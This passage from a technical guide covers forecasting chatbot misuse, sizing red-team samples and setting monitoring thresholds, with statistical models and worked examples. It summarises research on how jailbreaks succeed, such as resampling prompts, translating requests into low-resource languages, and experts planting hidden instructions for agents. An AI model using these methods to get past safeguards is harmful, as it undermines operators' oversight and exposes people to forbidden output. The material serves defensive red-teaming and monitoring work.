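A forecast of published counts needs a fourth factor, the share of attempts that the company detects and reports. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. According to TechStory, the company's explanations for the record number included more capacity for reviewing cases, new ways to upload images, and a fourfold increase in weekly users within a year. If the share of cases detected had also doubled, which is a guess, reports would have grown eightfold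 without any user behaving differently. On a logarithmic scale, user growth would account for two-thirds of that increase and increased detection for one-third. Reports can also outnumber offenders, because OpenAI may send several about the same user or picture.

### How probing spreads

The share who probe can grow as users learn from one another. Marketing researchers have a simple equation for this kind of spread, the Bass diffusion equation, named after Frank Bass. He introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), on the assumption that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. It predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when he applied it to past sales of eleven products. For probing, the equation becomes:

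new probers this week = (a + b × share of the pool who have already probed) × people in the pool who haven't

The pool is everyone who would eventually try. The number *a* is the weekly chance that someone starts without copying anyone, perhaps after reading a news story, and *b* is the strength of imitation. The equation suits jailbreaks reasonably well, since Piet and colleagues also describe them as spreading in two stages, where a few people discover a prompt and many others adopt it later.

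Suppose the pool is 50,000 people, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.5. Nobody has probed before week 1, so 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 people start that week. By the start of week 2, 1% of the pool has probed, so (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01) × 49,500 ≈ 743 more people start. Another 1,093 start in week 3. The number of people starting each week peaks at about 6,500 in week 10, then falls because few people are left to join.

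All three inputs are guesses at launch. The usual marketing values for *a* and *b*, about 0.03 and 0.38, are yearly rates for consumer products, so a forecast that used them would show a jailbreak spreading far too slowly.

The equation counts only first attempts, so the company has to add returning probers to get the total for a given week. If half of each week's probers return the following week, which is another guess, the chatbot will have about 10,500 active probers in week 9, close to the 10,000 in the running example. The forecast would fall almost to zero by week 20 unless new users keep joining the pool. A growing service should therefore enlarge the pool in its forecast each week in line with its sign-ups.

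### Why early counts don't reveal the final size

Very different forecasts fit the first few weeks of data. The table compares the example with two alternatives, one with slightly stronger imitation and one with twice the pool. In the larger pool, *a* is 0.005, so 500 people still start in week 1.

| New probers | Pool 50,000, *b* = 0.5 | Pool 50,000, *b* = 0.52 | Pool 100,000, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
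| Week 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Week 2 | 743 | 752 | 746 |
| Week 3 | 1,093 | 1,122 | 1,109 |
| Week 5 | 2,270 | 2,385 | 2,397 |
| Week 10 | 6,500 | 6,715 | 10,902 |

In week 5, the last two columns differ by 12 people, which is less than the 50 or so by which chance alone would typically move a count of that size. By week 10, they differ by more than 4,000.

A better fitting method can't fully solve this problem. In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the size of the pool from the counts alone. When nearly all the spread comes from imitation, forecasters can't accurately estimate the final number until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. The limit is less strict in the example, where hundreds of people a week start on their own, but the proof's formula still implies a typical error of at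 least 74% of the pool's size after week 3 and 16% after week 5. Those figures assume that the forecaster already knows how strongly people imitate each other, and they apply only to unbiased estimates, meaning ones that don't use outside information about the pool.

Outside information is therefore the best way to improve an early forecast. Baek and colleagues tested their theory on American flu seasons. Two-thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts were wrong about its height by more than 50%. When the researchers supplied the true size of the affected population, almost 90% of forecasts were within 50%. For COVID-19, they estimated that size in regions where infections had already peaked and applied it to similar regions where they hadn't. A company could estimate its pool the same way, using countries or features that launched earlier. It would then have to relabel the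 pool from "guessed" to "borrowed", and the estimate would still be wrong if the new feature attracted different kinds of users.

Without such help, the estimated pool is likely to be too small. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated market size is often close to the number of buyers already counted. In realistic simulations, the method could underestimate the size of the market by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. Across twelve real innovations, each 10% rise in the number of buyers so far raised the estimated market by about 5%. The estimates shifted more when the equation had more adjustable inputs. However, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* found that the direction of the bias depends on whether growth is skewed towards the start or the end.

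### How many times each prober tries

The number of attempts per prober depends partly on how the chatbot responds. Let *q* be the compliance rate, *c*₁ the chance that a user tries again after the model complies, and *c*₀ the chance after it refuses. The chance that any attempt leads to another is then *q* × *c*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *c*₀. Everyone makes a first attempt, that fraction makes a second, the same fraction of those makes a third, and so on. The total is:

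expected attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − *q* × *c*₁ − (1 − *q*) × *c*₀)

Suppose 70% of users try again after success and 50% after a refusal. A permissive model with a compliance rate of 80% gets 2.9 attempts per prober, and a strict one with a rate of 10% gets 2.1. If refusals provoke people instead, so that 50% try again after success and 70% after a refusal, the permissive model gets 2.2 and the strict one gets 3.1. For 10,000 probers, the totals are:

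| | Compliance rate 80% | Compliance rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Success encourages: attempts | 29,400 | 20,800 |
| Success encourages: fulfilled requests | 23,500 | 2,100 |
| Refusal provokes: attempts | 21,700 | 31,300 |
| Refusal provokes: fulfilled requests | 17,400 | 3,100 |

Making a model more permissive can therefore raise or lower the number of attempts, depending on which of the two chances is larger. But the number of fulfilled requests always rises as long as some users give up after a refusal, because a refusal can at most lead to retries that may succeed later, while compliance produces forbidden output immediately.

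The compliance rate is easy to measure, but the other two inputs are close to guesses. In the logs that Kireyev studied, roughly one refusal in ten led to another try in the same conversation, far below the 50% or 70% assumed here. Those logs don't link a refusal to retries in a new conversation, so the real figure is higher by an unknown amount. The retry rate also varies with the audience. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic, but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts. A company should treat borrowed values as placeholders until it can count how many of its own users try again within, say, a week.

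The formula also assumes that everyone is equally persistent. Suppose half of the probers have a 40% chance of trying again after each attempt and the other half have a 90% chance. The first half make an average of 1.7 attempts each and the second half make 10, so the overall average is 5.8. Using the average chance of 65% in the formula would give only 2.9. To avoid this mistake, the company should calculate the chance of trying again by dividing the number of attempts that led to another by the total number of attempts, instead of averaging a separate rate for each user.

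### Unequal users

A *gamma-Poisson model* deals with unequal users directly. It gives every user a personal average rate of attempts, drawn from a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can put most people near zero and a few far above it. Each user's weekly count then varies randomly around their own rate. The share of users who make no attempt in *t* weeks is:

(1 + *t* × *m* ÷ *k*)^(−*k*)

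Here *m* is the average number of attempts per user per week, and *k* describes how alike users are. A small *k* means that users differ greatly in how often they make attempts. In the running example, *m* is 0.03 and 99% of users make no attempt in a week, so *k* is about 0.0053.

With that one number, the company can make predictions to check against its logs:

- About 45% of a week's probers make a single attempt.
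- About 5% make ten or more, and together they produce 23% of all attempts.
- Over four weeks, 1.7% of users probe at least once, because many of the same people probe every week.
- About 68% of one week's probers probe again the next week.

If only half return, as the diffusion example assumed, some probers are losing interest and the assumption of steady rates is wrong. But steady rates are plausible for some users. In ordinary use of Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson found that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals, and future heavy users stood out from the start. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) describes WildChat users who repeatedly requested variations of the same story, sometimes for months. One sent more than 30 versions of a story about a time-travelling news editor. A user who wants forbidden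 stories might be just as regular.

The gamma-Poisson model probably underestimates the number of very heavy users. If fitted to the abusive Grok requests from February and March 2026, it would predict that 60% of the users responsible had one case each and that almost none had as many as twenty. In fact, 80% had one case, and the top nine accounts averaged about 34 cases each. A company with a similar pattern should forecast its few heaviest accounts separately and use the model for everyone else.

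A forecaster who treats every attempt as independent will also publish a range that is much too narrow, because some users make repeated attempts. One of Kireyev's groups contained 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, some of whom sent the same prompts many times. Allowing for this widened the margin of error more than sixfold, so about one-fortieth as many independent conversations would have been just as informative.

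### Publicity and scenarios

A forecaster can model a viral post or a news story as a temporary rise in *a* in the diffusion equation. If *a* jumps from 0.01 to 0.1 in week 3 and then returns to normal, about 5,500 people start probing that week instead of 1,093. The peak comes in week 8 instead of week 10, at nearly the same height, and the final total doesn't change because the publicity only makes people start sooner who would have probed anyway. If it also brings in people who would never have tried, the forecaster has to enlarge the pool.

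Nobody can say in which week this will happen, so it belongs in a separate scenario. The following invented scenarios describe week 20 of the running example:

| Scenario | Users | Share who probe | Attempts per prober | Total attempts | Guessed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual probers lose interest | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 2.2 | 17,600 | 20% |
| Growth in users only | 1,200,000 | 1% | 3 | 36,000 | 55% |
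| Probing also spreads | 1,200,000 | 2% | 3 | 72,000 | 20% |
| A surge of publicity | 1,500,000 | 5% | 2 | 150,000 | 5% |

The probability-weighted average is about 45,000 attempts. This is a reasonable figure for a yearly budget, but it describes individual weeks poorly because none of the scenarios is close to it. The company should keep all four scenarios and decide in advance how to respond to each. The surge could be much larger for a public image feature, given the fourteenfold rise in Grok's output that Conger and colleagues measured.

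In the scenarios, doubling the share of users who probe adds 36,000 attempts. By contrast, if the company drew a fresh million users with the same mix of habits, the gamma-Poisson model implies that chance would typically change the weekly total by only about 450. The company would therefore gain more from measuring the share who probe in each new group of users than from refining its statistical model.

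### Scoring and updating the forecast

A forecast is worth its trouble only if it beats a simple rule. The simplest is to predict the same number as last week. Suppose that there were 30,000 attempts in week 20 and that the company then issued a new forecast each week for the week ahead:

| Week | Actual attempts | Forecast | Error | Same as last week | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 33,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
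| 22 | 36,000 | 37,000 | 1,000 | 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 23 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 36,000 | 1,000 |
| 24 | 42,000 | 39,000 | 3,000 | 35,000 | 7,000 |
| Average | | | 2,500 | | 3,500 |

The forecast's average error is 29% smaller, but without week 24 the two methods would tie, so the company should wait for more weeks of data before trusting the forecast. It should also test the forecast over the period that matters for its decisions. If hiring a reviewer takes two months, a good forecast for next week is little help, and the company should instead compare a two-month forecast with today's number.

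The company should save every forecast with the date it was made. Baek and colleagues scored their COVID-19 forecasts this way, comparing early and late predictions of the same outcome. Forecasts based only on case counts were poor until shortly before the target date. Forecasts that also took the population size from regions past their peak were much better early on and about equally good at the end. Averaging the scores over all dates would have hidden how much this helped early on, when it mattered most.

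Ranges need a score too. If the company publishes ranges that should contain the actual number 80% of the time, it can count how often they do, but it could easily pass that test by making them very wide. A standard score is the range's width plus ten times the distance by which the actual number falls outside it, with lower scores being better. For example, if the range is 28,000 to 44,000 and the actual number is 45,000, the score is 16,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 26,000. A range of 20,000 to 60,000 would have contained the number but scored 40,000. The factor of ten applies to 80% ranges, and a 90% range would need a factor of twenty.

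The company should also score its forecasts of users, share and attempts per prober separately, because their errors can cancel out. At three attempts per prober, a forecast of 1,200,000 users and a 1% share gives 36,000 attempts, the same as an actual 1,000,000 users and a 1.2% share. The forecast total would be correct that week even though the company had missed a rise in the share of users who probe.

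New data should move the inputs gradually. One way is to treat the earlier estimate as if it came from a set number of users. Suppose that before launch the company used another service's data to estimate that 1% of users would probe, and it gives that estimate the weight of 2,000 users. If 2% of the first 8,000 real users probe, the new estimate is (2,000 × 1% + 8,000 × 2%) ÷ 10,000, or 1.8%. The weight is a guess, and it should be low if the other service is very different. It will matter less after a few weeks, when real users outnumber the 2,000.

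### Signs that the forecast is failing

A sudden change in the number of recorded attempts may come from a change of detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, Piet and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a detector made by Meta, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in their dataset, while their own continuously retrained detector missed 0.2%. A company that switched from PromptGuard to the retrained detector would immediately catch about 15% more jailbreaks, even if users did nothing new. It should run both detectors on the same few weeks of old messages and use the difference to adjust the earlier counts.

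Public report counts have been misread on a much larger scale. NCMEC received 485,000 reports related to AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and news reports described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its training data for known abuse images. By Amazon's account, none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and it had set its scanner so broadly that many matches were false. The reporting form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons. A growth curve fitted to those totals would mostly have reflected Amazon's scanning rather than users' attempts to misuse models.

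New laws can have a similar effect. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023. After the REPORT Act expanded what they had to report, they sent 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC considers the later figure more realistic, so the 2023 figure was too low to start a trend from.

Other warning signs appear in the forecast's own records:

- The estimated pool grows every time the company refits the diffusion equation. The early estimates were probably too small, and the current one may be too.
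- The forecast is too low, or too high, for several weeks in a row. Chance errors would fall on both sides, so one of the inputs has probably changed.
- Attempts jump, but most of the new ones share a template or come from a few accounts. This may be automated traffic like the translation jobs in WildChat.
- The detector's count drifts downwards, but reviewers find as many attempts as before in random samples. The detector is probably going out of date.
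- Attempts fall just after the company starts suspending accounts, and sign-ups rise. Some of the new users may be old probers with new accounts.

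## Choosing a red-team sample from the forecast

A forecast of 72,000 attempts in week 20 does not include how many of them the model will fulfil. Before a release, the company can find that out only by having a red team make similar attempts. The result depends heavily on which attempts the team makes. For example, experts might break a model in a third of their tries, while ordinary users succeed in one in fifty.

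### Measuring a rate or finding the worst case

A red team can estimate how often ordinary probing will succeed, or it can look for the worst output anyone could get. To estimate a rate, testers have to make the attempts that users are likely to make, including dull ones that nearly always fail. To find the worst failure, they should drop whatever isn't working and build on whatever is. One success proves that the failure is possible, but the share of attempts that succeeded is a poor estimate of how often users would succeed, because testers chose each attempt based on the result of the last.

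Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate has a clear meaning only when the population of attacks and the standard of success are defined. Published rates often lack both definitions. For example, one set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not break the rules it was supposed to test under any reasonable reading of them.

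User messages chosen because they made earlier models misbehave are a poor basis for a forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's set of such messages with a random sample of ordinary conversations, to which a new model wrote fresh replies. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the random sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the chosen messages 54%, little better than chance. The comparison covers only nine kinds of content, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

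### Strata and weights

A random sample of attempts will contain few of the rare kinds. A *stratified sample* avoids this. The company divides the expected attempts into groups, tests each group separately, and weights each result by the group's share of the forecast. It is useful to group attempts by the type of prober (casual, persistent or skilled), by whether the attempt is a single try or one of several, and by the type of harm. Testers should assign an attempt to a group before they see the model's reply. If they label a prompt "skilled" because it worked, skilled attempts will have a high success rate by definition.

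In this invented example, a red team runs 1,000 tests and deliberately includes many skilled attacks:

| | Forecast attempts | Share of forecast | Tests | Successes | Success rate | Forecast of fulfilled requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 43,200 | 60% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 864 |
| Persistent | 25,200 | 35% | 300 | 15 | 5% | 1,260 |
| Skilled | 3,600 | 5% | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1,080 |
| Total | 72,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 141 | | 3,204 |

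The testers succeeded 141 times in 1,000, or 14.1%. Applied to 72,000 attempts, that rate would give 10,152 fulfilled requests, more than three times too many, because 40% of the tests imitated people who make 5% of the attempts. The weighted rate is:

0.60 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 4.45%

Including so many skilled attacks was still a good idea. A sample in proportion to the forecast would have had only 50 of them, and the margin of error on their success rate would have been about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 4.5 for 400. Including the extra skilled attacks increases the margin on the overall rate only from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

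The weights have to be shares of attempts, not of people, because a few heavy probers make a large share of the attempts. The weights are also only as accurate as the forecast. If skilled probers turn out to make 10% of attempts and casual ones 55%, the same test results imply a rate of 5.85%, or 4,212 fulfilled requests. The company can redo this calculation for each of its scenarios without running another test.

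Using too many groups would leave too few tests in each. Three types of prober, single or repeated tries, and five types of harm make 30 groups, with about 33 tests each. The company can merge groups that it expects to behave alike, but it should keep the most severe harms separate so that averaging doesn't hide their results. If a group has no tests, the report on the exercise should list it as untested.

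The instructions given to testers also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave them all to the same AI attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming a different type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as switching to a different target model (1.31). On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general but 5% when they named a particular poison, probably because explicit requests set off refusals. People may react to instructions differently from an AI attacker, but a company should still keep its instructions for each stratum the same from one round to the next, because the effect of new instructions could be mistaken for a change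 in the model.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose none of the 1,000 tests produces anything forbidden. If the true success rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)^1000. That chance is 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. In a week of 72,000 attempts, a rate of 0.3% would mean 216 fulfilled requests. To bring the limit down to one fulfilled request a week, the team would need to run about 216,000 tests without getting any forbidden output.

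The limit of 0.3% applies only if the team drew the tests in the same proportions as the forecast. In the stratified example, even if the team tested 300 casual attempts and none succeeded, the success rate for casual attempts could still be about 1%, or about 430 fulfilled requests from casual probers alone.

A clean result also depends on how the replies are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models, and translated the replies back. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while an AI judge that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. Many replies had only translated the request, without refusing it or helping with it.

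Errors like these can make two equally safe models look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The correction used for counting attempts works here too, as long as the company measures the judge's error rates separately for each model and stratum.

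### Tests that share a script

The calculation for 1,000 clean tests treats them as independent, but they aren't if the team wrote 50 scripts and made 20 versions of each. For example, if the 20 versions of one script each have a pirate's parrot say a different curse, a model that has learned to refuse talking parrots will probably refuse all 20. The team would then learn little about how the model handles other requests.

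A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tests per script, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 versions per script and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. If none of the tests succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%, or more than 2,200 fulfilled requests a week. If ρ is 1, each script counts as a single test, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out, and the true rate could be almost 6%.

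Analysts often overlook the correlation between results from different versions of the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the margins of error in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. To correct for this, it resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when calculating a margin of error. A red team can resample whole scripts in the same way, though writing more scripts with fewer versions of each is better still. Even then, the usual methods for clustered tests become unreliable below about 50 clusters, which here means 50 scripts.

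### Asking the same thing again

A model's replies vary, so a user who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again. If the chance of a safe reply is *p*, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in *k* independent tries is 1 − *p*^*k*. But *p* differs from prompt to prompt. For a whole set of prompts, the chance is:

1 − E[*p*^*k*]

E means the average over all the prompts. The order of the steps matters, because the team has to raise each prompt's *p* to the power *k* before averaging. The two invented models below both give an unsafe reply to 1% of single tries:

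| Chance of at least one unsafe reply | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One prompt in 50 fails half the time, the rest never | 1% | 2% | 2% |

A team that tries every prompt once can't tell these models apart. It has to send at least some of its prompts many times.

A model that looks safe on one try can fail over many. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, without any jailbreak. Their stricter AI judge found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found a success for half of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, since picking the most harmful-looking of 100 replies gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100. Reviewers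 therefore have to read the flagged replies.

Persistence can also make up for a lack of skill. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified prompts to the same model up to 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts eventually worked. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The 83% is probably too high for a normal service, because the researchers set the model to answer much more randomly than usual and some of the prompts were harmless. Still, a team that gives its "skilled" testers 50 tries and its "casual" testers one will mostly measure the difference in tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises the same problem for attacks spread over several messages, which may succeed more often simply because they involve more searching.

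How fast the risk grows over many tries depends on the safest prompts, because those are the ones that have not yet produced an unsafe reply. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, Harvard's Kempner Institute, 2026) found that without a jailbreak, the share of prompts that had never produced an unsafe reply fell slowly, as a power of the number of tries. For example, it might halve each time the number of tries quadrupled. With a strong jailbreak added to the prompts, the share fell much faster, by at least a fixed proportion with every extra try, because even the safest prompts now had some minimum chance of failing each time. A small Llama model followed this faster pattern under attack, but a more capable model kept to the slower one.

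The slower pattern makes it possible to estimate the risk of many tries from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the formula:

share unbroken after *N* tries = share unbroken after *n* tries × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

The number α comes from how much the success rate varies between prompts. If 40% of prompts are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. In tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fitted numbers apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, simple changes to a prompt's spelling and layout worked less often than a specially trained attack model on one try,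 but more often by 15 tries.

The team should therefore take *k* from the forecast. In the running example, probers make three attempts on average, but about 5% of a week's probers make ten or more. The formula gives the share of prompts that eventually work, so the company should multiply it by the number of people who try that often, not by the 72,000 attempts. The formula assumes that every try is a fresh start, but real users often rephrase or argue instead, so tests of persistent probers should include some conversations where they do.

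### Failures too rare to appear in the tests

If one prompt in 50,000 reliably produces something terrible, a set of 1,000 tests will probably miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from small test sets. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce the harmful output, even when this was tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the ten riskiest prompts in the test set to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. On the scale −log(−log(probability)), the risk of the worst prompt rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so a forecaster can extend the line to larger sets.

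They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some forecasts were wrong by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake before a release.

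Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which is much quicker than checking whether its replies contain any useful instructions. In a smaller test with full replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time. All the prompts in a test came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. A company can use the method to learn that a failure is likely to appear as the number of attempts grows, but not to predict a new kind of attack.

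### Where to find testers

For ordinary probing, last month's users are usually the closest match to next month's. A company with logs can replay them by keeping a conversation up to one of the user's messages and having the new model write the reply. When Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations, their forecasts of how often new models would misbehave were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. The factor was 2.44 when they used the public WildChat dataset instead, so a company without logs can still make a rough estimate. However, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the test setup differed from the real service. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though it was more accurate for most of the behaviours that did change.

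Replay also can't show how users would react to a new model. If the old model refused a request, the log contains the user's response to the refusal, not what they would have asked for next if the model had complied. The log also contains no attempts to misuse features that didn't exist when it was recorded.

Simulated users (AI models playing the part of people) can supply the missing messages, but so far they don't behave much like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and rarely got frustrated. The best scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*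 (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users on coding and writing. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, the best simulator scored about 0.25 for coding, while two groups of real users compared with each other scored 0.03. Combining simulators that behaved differently narrowed the gap. Neither paper studied probing, where frustration and stubbornness probably matter more than in booking a flight. A company should use simulated users to generate varied follow-up messages, and take the number of tries from real logs.

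Paid crowd workers attack models because someone has asked them to. Their results can help estimate how often a type of attempt succeeds, but not how many users will make it. The workers may also come from a narrow population. All the participants in *STAR* (2024), who spent 1,614 hours attacking models, lived in the United States.

People who volunteer for public challenges are far more persistent than most users. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a website of hacking puzzles. The median participant made 18 attempts and the average was 128. One person made 37,698, or 18% of the total. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but participants eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they tried, so a report could give either figure as "the success rate". Skill also varies greatly, and *The Attacker Moves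 Second* (2025) warns that the average participant in an open competition can make a model look safer than it is. Some participants hardly attack at all, and most of the conversations that Creo and colleagues sampled from the DEF CON events and ShareGPT were not jailbreak attempts. A company that uses such data should label the attempts itself and limit how much any one person's attempts count.

Hired experts and bounty hunters, whom companies pay for the failures they find, are better suited to finding the worst case. Most of the people invited to the bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) already had jailbreaking experience, and some hunted bugs full-time. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours trying to plant hidden instructions for AI agents, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 strategies, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52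 per success. This 13% success rate can't be used to forecast ordinary probing, because the experts could see the result of each attack and adjust the next one.

A company's own staff are the easiest testers to find. They know the rules and perhaps the filters, so they can check a suspected weakness quickly. But they may overlook requests that would occur to a bored teenager. They are probably most useful for turning new misuse attempts found in the logs into tests and for judging borderline replies.

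### When to draw a new sample

A red-team sample goes out of date as misuse attempts drift, just as a detector does. Old tests can also become too easy because the company has trained the model to refuse them. To detect both problems, the company can keep the newest logged attempts, say from the last two weeks, away from everyone who trains the model or its filters, then run the current model on those attempts and on the old test set.

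Suppose 20 of 500 old attempts succeed (4%) and 40 of 500 new ones do (8%). If the attempts are independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so the company should draw a new sample. If only 25 of the new attempts succeed (5%), it can keep the old sample. A company that checks every week will get occasional false alarms, so unless the harm is severe, it could wait for a second week with a large gap before replacing the sample.

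The company should make this comparison within each stratum. If skilled attempts succeed as often as before but there are now more of them, the tests are still good and only the weights need changing. If the success rate has risen among casual attempts, users have probably found a new wording, and the team needs new scripts. After each check, the company adds the held-out attempts to the test set and holds out the next two weeks of attempts.

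## Setting monitoring thresholds as attempts grow

After release, the company must find real probing attempts among millions of harmless messages. Its detector scores each message and flags those whose scores pass a threshold. The best threshold depends on how common misuse is, so the company should adjust it as the forecast changes. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate monitors for requests and replies are now standard for the most advanced models, though monitors that read text can add significant delays and computation.

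### How many flags are correct

Suppose each user in the running example sends 20 messages a week. The company's detector catches 99.7% of attempts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, like the one Piet and colleagues retrained every week.

| | 30,000 attempts | 72,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 20,000,000 | 24,000,000 |
| Attempts flagged | 29,910 | 71,784 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,970 | 23,928 |
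| Total flags | 49,880 | 95,712 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 75% |

*Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, improves because attempts have grown much faster than harmless messages. But reviewers now have almost twice as many flags to read, so a manager who looked only at precision would wrongly think the reviewers' job was getting easier.

The 99.7% figure is probably too optimistic for most services. It comes from reusable jailbreaks, which often share distinctive phrases, whereas many probing attempts are plain requests.

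If the company never retrains its detector, it will also miss more attempts as their form drifts. If the false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, as Piet and colleagues measured, while weekly attempts grew from 30,000 to 72,000, weekly misses would rise from 60 to 3,960. Growth alone would raise them to 144, and drift alone to 1,650. The company would see little sign of this in its flags, because there would be only 4% fewer than with a newly trained detector, and 74% would still be correct.

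### Weighing false alarms against misses

A threshold should reflect the costs of both kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a particular message is a probing attempt, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the message costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and ignoring it costs *p* × *M*. The company should therefore flag it when:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *F* ÷ *M*

The left side is the odds that the message is an attempt. By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the message's *likelihood ratio* times the misuse share divided by the harmless share. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a message is among probing attempts than among harmless messages. Substituting this gives the rule:

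flag when likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (harmless share ÷ misuse share)

Suppose missing an attempt is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With 30,000 attempts a week, there are 666 harmless messages for every attempt, so the company should flag a message only if its likelihood ratio is above 666 ÷ 50, or 13.3. If 2% of attempts mention a talking parrot but only 0.2% of harmless messages do, a message that mentions one has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the company should ignore it. With 72,000 attempts a week, there are only 332 harmless messages per attempt, so the threshold falls to 6.6 and the company should flag the same message. The chance that it is an attempt has risen from 1.5% to 2.9%, passing the break-even point of about 2%.

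The company can work out the bar for each of its forecast scenarios in advance:

| Scenario for week 20 | Attempts | Total flags at the current threshold | Share correct | Bar for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual probers lose interest | 17,600 | 37,500 | 47% | 22.7 |
| Growth in users only | 36,000 | 59,900 | 60% | 13.3 |
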